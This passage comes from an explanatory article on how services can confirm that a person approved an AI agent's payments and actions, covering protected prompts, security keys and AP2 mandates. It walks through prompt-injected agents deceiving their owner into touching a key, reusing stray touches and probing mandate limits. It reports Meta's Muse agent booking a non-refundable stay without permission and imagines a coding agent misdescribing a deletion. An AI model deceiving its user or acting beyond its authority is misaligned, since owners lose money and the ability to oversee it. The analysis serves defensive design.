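3. The secure world takes over the screen and the touch sensor and shows the picture with an OK button.
4. If the user presses OK, the secure world signs a hash of the picture, a random number from the server, and the time between showing the picture and the press.
5. The server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the picture it drew. It can also refuse a press that came too soon for anyone to have read the text.

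Li and colleagues tested this on a Xiaomi phone after giving their own malware full control of Android. Injected taps had no effect, because the secure world reads touches directly from the hardware. Drawing a fake screen over the app also failed, because the secure world displayed its picture on top. Signing took 56 milliseconds. Loading and showing the picture took 376 milliseconds, compared with 208 for an ordinary screen in the same app. The secure world needed about 1,300 lines of extra code.

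The way the system compares pictures would need changing before a bank could use it. The researchers used a 64-bit perceptual hash, which tolerates scaling because pictures that look alike get similar or identical values. Changing one digit of an amount might not change the hash, so the server could miss malware replacing its picture with an almost identical one, unless the secure world checked the server's signature before displaying anything.

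VButton also has a version without the extra prompt, in which the app draws the button itself and the secure world captures the displayed image at random moments to check that nothing has replaced the button. This works for a button whose label describes the whole action, such as "Follow User X", but not for a payment whose details appear elsewhere on the page.

Li and colleagues list attacks that remain:

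- An attacker can claim that the victim's phone has no secure world, and a server that also serves older phones and PCs may accept that. They suggest refusing such claims once a customer has used VButton on a device.
- A fake app can collect a harmless tap from the victim while an accomplice with a real VButton phone approves something else. Requiring customers to register their own phones prevents this.
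- Whoever picks up an unlocked phone can approve anything, because VButton doesn't check who is pressing.

### Android Protected Confirmation

Google built the same idea into Android. An app supplies a sentence, the phone displays it, and the user accepts or refuses. According to Google's *ConfirmationPrompt*, acceptance shows "with high confidence" that the user has seen the text, even if an attacker controls Android's kernel. The app signs the confirmation with a key whose certificates show that it was made for this purpose, then sends the signed confirmation to the relying party.

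The signed data also contains a field that the user never sees, meant for a random number that stops anyone from replaying an old approval. Google warns relying parties to compare the displayed text with what they expect, because that text is the only part the user has approved. If a bank put the payee's name in the hidden field, Mara's phone would sign a name she had never seen. Google's *Android Protected Confirmation* claims that the signature indicates the user "has agreed" to the statement. This overstates what the mechanism shows, since someone can accept a sentence without reading it.

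Android's developers once marked Android Protected Confirmation as deprecated. OmniROM, a project that builds its own version of Android, keeps a copy of the change, titled *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*. In it, the developers explain that phone makers had to maintain a lot of display code in each device's secure environment because they couldn't share a single version, and that few app developers used the feature. They recommended keys that work only after the owner has authenticated, but admitted that these are less secure than a protected display.

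The developers then withdrew the change. OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* gives the reason as an "inadvertent partial deprecation", which leaves open whether they had changed their minds or planned to complete the deprecation later. Google's reference page, last updated in February 2026, does not mark the feature as deprecated. So Android still supports it, but only on phones with the necessary hardware, and an app has to check each phone for it.

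VButton probably didn't spread because a phone maker would have to keep its secure-world drivers working across all its models, even though most apps wouldn't use them. Li and colleagues expected deployment to take little effort because their drivers were only about 800 lines long, but they had written them for two devices.

Google also notes that the prompt may be unavailable while accessibility services are running. This would stop banking trojans and agents that press buttons through those services. It could also stop a blind customer using a screen reader from approving a payment. The bank would then have to offer another way to approve payments, which attackers would also use if it were weaker.

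### Apple's secure intent

Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link from a button to the Secure Enclave, a protected component separate from the main processor. The link protects the button press but not the screen. To confirm intent, the owner presses the side button twice on an iPhone with Face ID, or scans a fingerprint on a device with Touch ID. Apple says it designed the link so that even software running in the kernel can't fake a press. Apple uses the link to confirm Apple Pay transactions.

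When the sensor is in a wireless keyboard, no physical link joins it to the Mac's Secure Enclave. Daring Fireball's *‘Secure Intent’ on Apple Devices* (2021), a post on a long-running blog about Apple, originally supposed that the keyboard had its own Secure Enclave, but was later corrected. Apple requires secure intent when the owner pairs the keyboard, so a press on the Mac itself establishes trust in the keyboard for later scans. Those scans depend on the wireless connection being as hard to fake as a wired one.

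Daring Fireball also notes that a Mac can accept a double-click on a paired Apple Watch to confirm purchases and administrator-level actions. An agent on the Mac should be unable to give this confirmation itself, because it cannot press the button on Mara's watch.

Apple's claim about software in the kernel covers the press but not what the owner sees when she presses. An ordinary program has limited power over Apple's payment prompts, but software that had taken over the operating system could presumably show her one amount and request another, even though her double press was genuine.

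### Products for approving an agent's actions

According to a FIDO Alliance draft (2024) of CTAP, the protocol that computers use to talk to security keys, a security key may have a built-in way to collect a gesture as evidence of interaction. If it has a touch sensor, the computer can't access the sensor or the signing key. But the security key has no screen, so its owner has to trust the computer to show her what she is signing.

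Several companies now sell this touch as a way to supervise agents. Yubico released YubiKey firmware 5.8, which supports CTAP 2.3, on 21 July 2026. Tech Times, in a passage republished by the FIDO Alliance, wrote that touching the key to approve an agent's database change proves "that a human consciously authorized that specific action". Yubico's *Beyond the login* more cautiously describes binding an agent's high-risk decisions to a mandatory touch.

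A signing extension called previewSign makes this possible. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* explains that the key signs exactly the message the application supplies, instead of the usual sign-in data. A company could have the key sign the database command itself, and anyone with the public key could check the signature later.

The key adds nothing to the message, including the UP and UV flags. According to Yubico's documentation, the developer chooses a user-presence and user-verification policy for each signing key pair when creating it. *Add "sign" extension* (Lundberg, 2024), the original proposal to W3C, lists "possibly unattended" security keys among the intended uses. The signature alone shows only that the YubiKey signed the command. To conclude that somebody touched the YubiKey, an auditor also needs reliable evidence of the policy under which the key pair was created.

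The extension is also unfinished. Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* warns that it is likely to change before the final standard, and Corbado's *Passkey signing* reports that no stable browser supported it in September 2026. Yubico's *YubiKey 5.8 early access* points developers to PIV, the key's smart-card function, for signatures that a business needs today. Developers at Yubico's online event in August nevertheless built several prototypes on previewSign. Yubico's *Code and connections* names Digital-Hanko, Sentinel, TriageCore Signed Intent and IntentLock, which made an agent wait for a tap before a high-risk operation.

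The new firmware also supports Secure Payment Confirmation. W3C's draft favours built-in authenticators, so buyers may have to wait before a shop's page can use a separate key for it.

The developer embesozzi describes a prototype that puts passkey approval inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When the agent attempts a protected administrative action, a gateway between the agent and the company's systems checks the action against a policy. If the policy requires approval, the gateway pauses the work and sends a passkey challenge. A hook, a small program that Claude Code runs at set moments, extracts the challenge and starts a local script. The user sees a request in the terminal and approves it with a passkey. The action goes ahead once the server has verified the signature.

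This improves on letting the agent act for hours on one sign-in, the problem embesozzi aimed to solve. However, the signature is linked to the action only through the server's record of which challenge belonged to which operation. The request also appears in the window where the agent works, and a script on the same computer handles it. Without a browser to verify the requesting site's address, that script presumably has to do so. An agent allowed to edit any file on the machine might be able to edit the script.

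A fingerprint card offers better evidence of who gave the approval than a key that only needs a touch, because a colleague who borrows the card can't use it. Biometric Update's *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (2026) reports that the company Token introduced one in October, to go with software for approving agents' actions that it had released in June. The card checks the fingerprint itself, and Token says a login takes less than two seconds.

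| Product | What the person sees | What the device signs |
|---|---|---|
| YubiKey 5.8 with previewSign | Whatever the application shows on the computer | The message that the application supplies, with nothing added |
| Passkey approval in Claude Code | A request in the agent's terminal | A passkey sign-in message, whose challenge the server has linked to the action |
| Token's fingerprint card | Whatever the approval software shows | A passkey sign-in message, if the software uses the card as an ordinary authenticator |

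### Proofs that a live person took part

A service can ask for evidence of a living body instead of protecting a button. iProov, which sells face checks, has released an open-source proposal called the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS). According to Biometric Update, iProov's technology chief, Dominic Forrest, argues that a service should use proof that an agent doesn't have, such as a live face. He says a passkey alone doesn't show whether a human or an agent gave the authorisation.

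That is true of a service that accepts any passkey, but not of one that requires a touch-sensor key of a known model. A face check has a similar problem, because the camera on Mara's laptop sends its pictures through the operating system, where an agent with enough control might substitute a recording or a generated face. The check looks for signs of substitution but, like the detectors that analyze typing, it misses some fakes and raises false alarms. A camera wired directly to protected hardware would bypass the operating system. Even then, the check would count as approval only together with a deliberate gesture, as in NIST's rule on authentication intent, and a reliable display of the terms.

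Other services try to show that an agent is acting for a real person. In October 2026, Tools for Humanity launched a version of its World ID for banking and finance, intended for transactions by agents. World ID is a biometric proof of personhood, a credential meant to show that its holder is a real and unique human without necessarily identifying them. The identity company Proof instead uses a protocol called x401, which ties an agent's requests to a verified identity and lets users authorise them with the biometrics on their own devices.

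A previously issued credential can't by itself show that anyone is present now. The service has to check the holder again at the moment of approval. Otherwise, it can't distinguish the credential's owner from an agent that can use the stored credential.

| Evidence | Did a human act now? | Was it the right human? | Did they agree to this act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch on a security key, no PIN | Yes, unless a machine pressed it | Not shown | Not shown |
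| Fingerprint on a card | Yes | Yes, if only the owner has enrolled | Not shown |
| Live face check | Yes, if nobody can replace the camera's pictures | Yes, if it matches an enrolled face | Not shown without a gesture and the terms |
| Proof of personhood | Only if the service checks again | Not shown, unless linked to the account | Not shown |
| Protected prompt on a phone | Yes | Only if the owner also authenticates | They saw the terms and pressed a button |

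All of these checks also take time. Forrest spoke of people with more than a hundred agents working for them. If each of a hundred agents asked for approval four times a day and each face check took ten seconds, their owner would spend about 67 minutes a day looking into a camera. Services will have to reserve such checks for the actions that warrant them.

### A touch for the wrong request

The laptop's screen is still a weak point when Mara uses a good security key. Suppose her agent has been hijacked and she has returned to her desk:

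1. The agent opens her bank's site and enters a payment of €842.00 to the attacker.
2. The bank asks for a passkey. The browser's prompt names the bank and Mara's account, but not the payment.
3. The agent writes in its chat window that the electricity bill of €84.20 is ready and asks her to touch her key.
4. She touches it. The key signs, and the bank finds a correct challenge, origin and signature.

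Every device in this example worked as its maker intended. The agent only had to give Mara a believable reason to touch the key. It didn't need to forge a touch, steal a key, or cover the browser's prompt with a false one. The attestation of her excellent security key makes the payment look more trustworthy to the bank.

The agent can also exploit a touch that Mara meant for something else. If she is about to sign in to her email, the agent can start its own request a moment earlier. She sees the key blink and touches it, which approves the agent's request, and then the key blinks again for her own sign-in. Most people would assume that the first touch hadn't registered.

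The same thing can happen without an attacker. A coding agent might tell its owner that it is about to tidy up a database table, when the command it has prepared deletes records that somebody needs. If she relies on the agent's summary, her tap approves the deletion. With previewSign, the signature would cover the exact command, which would help the company work out afterwards what happened, but she would still have approved the deletion without knowing.

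Secure Payment Confirmation does better because its dialog shows the amount and payee, but an agent that controls the whole laptop might cover the dialog with its own window. Showing these details on a phone that the laptop can't operate is a stronger remedy, and most people already own a phone. The bank's app would show €842.00 and the attacker's name on a screen the agent can't draw on. The phone's operating system must still be secure, unless the app uses a protected prompt.

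Another option is a security key with its own small screen. Under the ordinary passkey protocol, the computer sends the key only the site's domain and a hash, so the key could show the bank's name but couldn't recover the payment amount. The application would have to send the payment in readable form, and the key would have to display the same data that it signs. An extension like previewSign could carry such a message, provided that the application sends the text rather than only its hash. A database command several pages long wouldn't fit on such a small screen. VButton handled long messages by having the user confirm each page, though Li and colleagues acknowledged that users might not check them all.

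Mara also has to know what the right details are. If the attacker changes only the account number, a protected screen will accurately show her the new number, but she will have no reason to notice the change because the agent read the bill. Her bank has a record of the account she paid last time, so telling her that she has never sent money to this account before would probably help her more than showing the number itself.

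## Declared agents and authority granted in advance

Mara could sign limits on a payment before she goes to the kitchen, and her agent could then pay the bill while identifying itself as an agent. Her bank would only have to check that the payment stayed within those limits, without working out whether a person pressed Pay.

A signed statement of what an agent may do is called a mandate. A direct debit already does much the same for a regular bill, since the customer approves it once and the company collects each payment. Mandates for agents are meant for purchases whose details nobody knows in advance. Google announced a design for them, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a person who wants two concert tickets near the main stage as soon as they become available, for no more than $1,000.

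AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection. AP2 therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on limits that other companies check with ordinary code.

### Who signs what

AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent gives it to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card. It goes to the merchant's payment processor and to the credential provider, the company (such as a digital wallet provider) that holds the customer's payment details. The card network may also receive it.

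The customer approves both on a "trusted surface", a screen that displays the terms and checks who is approving them. It could be a wallet, a bank's app or a separate part of the agent's own app, but the specification bars language models from it.

AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out a purchase with the customer present:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a description of it.
2. The agent drafts both mandates for that basket, and the trusted surface displays them.
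3. The customer approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for that purchase.
5. The merchant checks that the checkout mandate matches the current basket, then starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to the same basket. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

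Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed description, so nobody can use them to pay for a different basket.

If the customer will be absent, she signs "open" mandates beforehand. They contain conditions instead of a finished basket, plus the agent's public key. When the agent finds something suitable, it fills in "closed" mandates for that purchase and signs them with its private key. The merchant and the credential provider each receive the open mandate and the closed one, verify both signatures, and check the purchase against the conditions. A company that doesn't recognise a condition has to treat it as failed, so an old system can't let a payment through by ignoring a new kind of limit.

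AP2 has two models for the customer's signature. In one, an outside issuer gives the customer a digital credential, and she signs with its key. In the other, the company that makes the agent gets her consent on its own screen, then signs with its own key. The second is simpler, but the bank has to rely on the company's claim that she agreed. The documentation requires the company to prevent the agent from accessing that key.

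### Mara's bill as a mandate

Suppose the electricity company accepts AP2 mandates, and Mara's bank runs the wallet that holds her card. Before she goes to the kitchen, she approves these conditions on her phone:

| Condition | Value | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Her electricity company | Bank |
| Item | This month's bill, once | Electricity company |
| Ceiling | €90.00 | Bank |
| Card | Her usual card | Bank |
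| Expiry | One hour after signing | Both |

She sets the ceiling above last month's bill because she hasn't seen the new one. An hour is also the lifetime of the sample mandates in AP2's documentation, and the specification recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task. The agent finds a bill for €84.20 and signs closed mandates for it. The bank pays because the payee matches and the amount is under the €90 ceiling.

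Now suppose hidden text in an email hijacks the agent just after she signs:

| What the hijacked agent tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Pay €84.20 to the attacker | The bank refuses, because the payee isn't on the list |
| Pay the electricity company €842.00 | The bank refuses, because the amount exceeds the ceiling |
| Pay the bill the next day | Both refuse, because the mandates have expired |
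| Pass the open mandates to another program | Both refuse, because that program lacks the agent's key |
| Pay the attacker's own electricity bill | The company refuses, but only because the mandate names Mara's bill |
| Add a €5 repair plan to the bill | The company refuses, because the plan isn't among the listed items |
| Pay the bill twice within the hour | The second payment may succeed |
| Use Mara's stored card at a shop that doesn't ask for mandates | The mandate has no effect |

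The design is vulnerable to double payment. AP2 forbids an agent from using an open mandate again until it has received a rejection, but the designers assume that the agent itself may be hostile. Their remedy is to keep the agent's signing key behind ordinary code that refuses to sign twice. The credential provider, the network and the payment processor may also reject overlapping mandates, but the specification doesn't require them to.

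The last row matters most on a laptop like Mara's. A mandate limits an agent only where somebody asks for one, and a device-wide agent can spend money in other ways, including at any shop where she is already signed in. She gets the mandate's full benefit only if the agent can't spend money in those other ways.

Because the agent drafts the mandates, an agent hijacked before Mara signs can write the attacker's name into the payee condition. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back its interpretation of the customer's request, and the trusted surface will show the attacker's name, but Mara still has to notice it. If the agent could operate the trusted surface itself, it could sign its own mandate. The scheme therefore still needs one sound presence check, when the person signs, and the hardware described in the last section would help with that check.

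Cancelling a mandate is harder than it should be. AP2 recommends that the agent provide a way to manage active mandates, but leaves it to others to define how to manage them on a trusted surface outside the agent. Mara can't rely on a hijacked agent to cancel its own authority, so a short expiry protects her better. She could also ask her bank to block the card.

The documentation defines the ceiling in cents, and its full sample mandate uses 20000 for $200, but a shorter example gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. If the wallet wrote Mara's €90 ceiling as 9000 and the bank read that number as euros, the ceiling would become €9,000.

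Mara could also sign one mandate for a year of bills, with up to twelve monthly payments of at most €90. The most it could cost her is €1,080. If she adds a total budget of €1,000, the limit becomes the smaller figure:

worst-case loss = min(number of payments × ceiling, budget)

The bank has to keep a running total, since no single payment shows how much the agent has already spent. At €84.20 a month, the first eleven bills come to €926.20. The twelfth would bring the total to €1,010.40, so the bank refuses it, and Mara has to approve that bill herself or sign a new mandate.

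In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can together serve as evidence of what the user and the companies saw, according to AP2. They record what a correctly working screen displayed, but not whether Mara read it. AP2 leaves it to the payment networks to decide who bears a loss.

### Verifiable Intent and the work at FIDO

Mastercard developed a related design with Google, called Verifiable Intent. Ecosyste.ms, a site that copies the descriptions of open-source projects, shows how it divides the evidence into layers:

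- The credential provider signs the first layer, which contains the customer's email address, the last four digits of the card and a public key whose private half is on the customer's device. It lasts about a year.
- The customer's device signs the second layer. If she approves a particular purchase, this layer contains the final basket and price. If she delegates the decision, it contains her conditions and the agent's key.
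- The agent signs a third layer, used only for delegated purchases, when it buys something.

Legal Context Protocol, a third-party summary, puts the lifetime of the second layer at about 15 minutes for a particular purchase and between 24 hours and 30 days for a delegated one. It also lists limits on merchant type and geography. A 30-day mandate suits someone waiting for a price to drop, but also gives an attacker a month to find a way to hijack the agent.

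Mastercard plans to build the system into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents, and describes it as "cryptographic proof of authorization". That description is fair if authorization means agreeing to conditions, but the proof doesn't show that the customer wanted the particular item the agent bought. If she allowed any black shoes under $100, and a hostile web page steers the agent towards the worst pair in the shop, every signature will still be valid. AP2's designers accept this risk and aim only to put a firm limit on the damage.

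Neither design is a finished industry standard. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that Google and Mastercard had contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points for its own specifications. Its payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is writing rules for purchases by agents. A new group on agent sign-in has chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI and vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. The FIDO Alliance gave the work three aims:

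- People should be able to instruct agents in a way that resists phishing and doesn't require handing over passwords.
- Services should be able to verify that an agent acts for a signed-in user and within set limits.
- Agents should be able to make purchases inside boundaries that the user controls, and services should be able to verify the user's authorization.

FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both groups as still developing their specifications. It lists revocation as part of the second aim, which could close the gap in cancelling AP2 mandates. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, warns that without a common standard, companies will produce incompatible payment models with different meanings and security levels. AP2's ceiling can be read in two ways, so such differences could arise even within a single design.

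### What a signed request proves

A website may want to know whether a visitor is an agent, and who runs it, well before payment comes up. AP2 leaves this to the shopping systems that use it, because its limits are meant to hold even for an untrustworthy agent. Mastercard's scheme includes Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, which Legal Context Protocol describes as a check of an agent's credentials at the content delivery network, the servers between visitors and a website.

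A site can use signatures to recognize declared agents. The company that runs the agent keeps a private key, publishes the matching public key, and signs the requests its agent sends. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed the request and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. This is much better evidence than a visitor's typing rhythm, and it doesn't misclassify people who use assistive software.

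But the signature doesn't identify Mara unless the company adds something that ties the request to her. It also doesn't show that she asked for anything. A hijacked agent's requests still carry a valid signature, because hijacking the agent changes its instructions but doesn't change its key. If the agent runs on Mara's laptop and the private key is stored there, other software on the laptop may be able to copy or use the key. If the company keeps the key on its servers instead, it has to sign requests from a machine it doesn't control.

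A missing signature also proves very little, because an unsigned request may come from a person or from an agent that doesn't identify itself.

Indicio, which sells digital identity credentials, argues that the payment designs share part of this weakness. In a November 2026 webinar, covered in Biometric Update's *Indicio*, a speaker described a traveller called Sarah who gives a household assistant her frequent flyer login so that it can watch fares. One night it redeems 120,000 of her miles. The airline can't tell whether her husband asked about a flight or somebody hijacked the account. Trevor Butterworth of Indicio said that AP2 and Verifiable Intent deal with authorization but don't independently establish who the person behind the agent is.

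The point is weaker for card payments, where the issuer already knows its customer and Verifiable Intent ties her device key to her card, than for miles, which involve no card. Indicio proposes that a government, bank or airline issue Sarah a credential, that she use it to authorise her agent, and that the agent present this proof with its own signature. That would help the airline establish whether Sarah or her husband authorised the agent. If an attacker later hijacked an agent that Sarah had authorised, the identity evidence would still point to her, so the airline would also need to know the limits she had set.

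A report by the World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, recommends keeping a record of each grant of authority. The record would identify the agent, the person it represents and whoever granted the authority. It would also list the permitted acts and their limits, the period of validity, the grant's current status, and whether the agent may pass the authority on. AP2 covers the acts, limits and period, but its current version doesn't define how one shopping agent could hand a mandate to another.

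### How services respond

Some services have decided to block agents rather than wait for better evidence. According to Biometric Update's account of the webinar, United Airlines said on 11 November 2026 that it would block unauthorized third-party agents. It had seen exposed sensitive information, unintended purchases, account changes and misuse of its frequent flyer programme. Butterworth said Amazon had recently shut off agents it considered unauthorized. Amazon is also a vice-chair of FIDO's group on agent sign-in, so it may object mainly to agents it can't identify or hasn't approved, rather than to agents in general.

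Delta Air Lines lets agents book flights through customers' signed-in accounts but holds the customers responsible for overseeing and authorizing the transactions. This rule is sensible when an agent buys what it was told to buy, because it treats the agent as a tool and the airline doesn't have to detect it. But it could leave Sarah responsible for her missing miles, even if she had no practical way to oversee an agent that redeemed them at night.

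United has serious reasons for a ban, but it can enforce one only against agents it recognises. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Cloudflare's free controls stopped only Manus, which identifies itself. If identifying itself gets an agent blocked, its maker has a reason to stop identifying it, and users, who mostly want their flight booked, have a reason to prefer agents that don't identify themselves. Michael Zureik, who moderated the webinar, predicted that bans would be short-lived. He advises Indicio and has an interest in that prediction, but these incentives support it.

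Criminals won't declare their agents, and no identification scheme can change that. A thief will run an agent that looks like a person at a keyboard. But a service can make declaring an agent more useful than hiding it. An electricity company, for example, could accept a payment from a signed agent with a valid mandate without further checks, and require a fresh touch on a separate device from everyone else. A thief's agent would then gain nothing by not declaring itself.

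The arrangement fails if the ordinary checks are still easier to pass. Suppose a bank requires a mandate from agents that identify themselves but accepts a click and a texted code from anyone else. A hijacked agent on Mara's laptop can ignore its mandate and go through the ordinary checks, which it can pass for the reasons given in earlier sections. Mandates would protect her from this only if the bank also strengthened those checks, and the added effort would fall mostly on customers who have never used an agent.

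### When the agent has to ask again

Agent products also have their own confirmation steps. Claude for Chrome asks before acting unless the owner has turned this off, and the first Doubao phone left payment to the user. But these steps run inside the product whose behaviour is in question, and a shop can't tell whether they took place. Meta employees testing the company's Muse agent reported that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission, according to internal chats that Reuters obtained. Meta called the problems in those chats "isolated incidents".

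Even when an agent has a mandate, the merchant and the bank can still require the customer's approval or authentication. If an AP2 merchant can't confirm that a purchase meets the mandate's conditions, it may return an error that brings the customer back to approve the finished basket. The documentation gives the example of a request that doesn't name a specific product. Merchants, banks and credential providers can also send the customer an ordinary bank challenge, and they may receive a signal that an agent is involved. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that Verifiable Intent is meant to give merchants enough information to judge whether a delegated purchase needs another confirmation.

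How often this happens depends largely on how the customer writes her mandates. Suppose Mara's agent makes 40 purchases a month, of which 36 are from ten shops she uses regularly and four are from shops that are new to her. These figures are invented, as are the limits:

| Mandates | Approvals a month | Most a hijacked agent could spend | Where it could spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each purchase | 40 | One purchase, if she checks each mandate | The shop named in it |
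| One for the ten regular shops, with a budget of €1,500, and one for each new shop | 5 | €1,500, plus any mandate still open for a new shop | Shops she has approved |
| One for any shop, with a budget of €1,500 | 1 | €1,500 | Anywhere that accepts mandates, including the attacker's own shop |

With 40 approvals a month, Mara would probably develop prompt fatigue and stop checking the details that make a narrow mandate safe. With one broad approval, the bank still enforces the budget, but an attacker who sets up a shop can collect all of it. The middle row requires five approvals and removes the attacker's easiest way to get paid. A list of payees therefore protects better against a hijacked agent than a lower spending ceiling does, provided that the listed shops can't pass the money on. Listing a marketplace where anyone can sell would undo much of the benefit.

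A hijacked agent could also order a phone from a shop on Mara's list and have it delivered to the attacker. AP2 defines conditions on items, merchants, amounts, cards and dates, but none on the delivery address. Others may define new conditions, and one for the address would be useful. Until then, the shop could ask Mara to confirm a new address herself, as many shops already do when a person changes it.

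Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, wants ways of delegating that people can understand and control, with security that works "without constant user intervention". Electricity bills and weekly groceries fit that aim well because the payee stays the same and the amount varies little. A holiday flight doesn't fit it well, because the airline, price and dates are all undecided when the agent starts looking. Mara would have to sign a broad grant of authority in advance or wait until the agent had found a flight, when she could see the price and airline and approve that flight.
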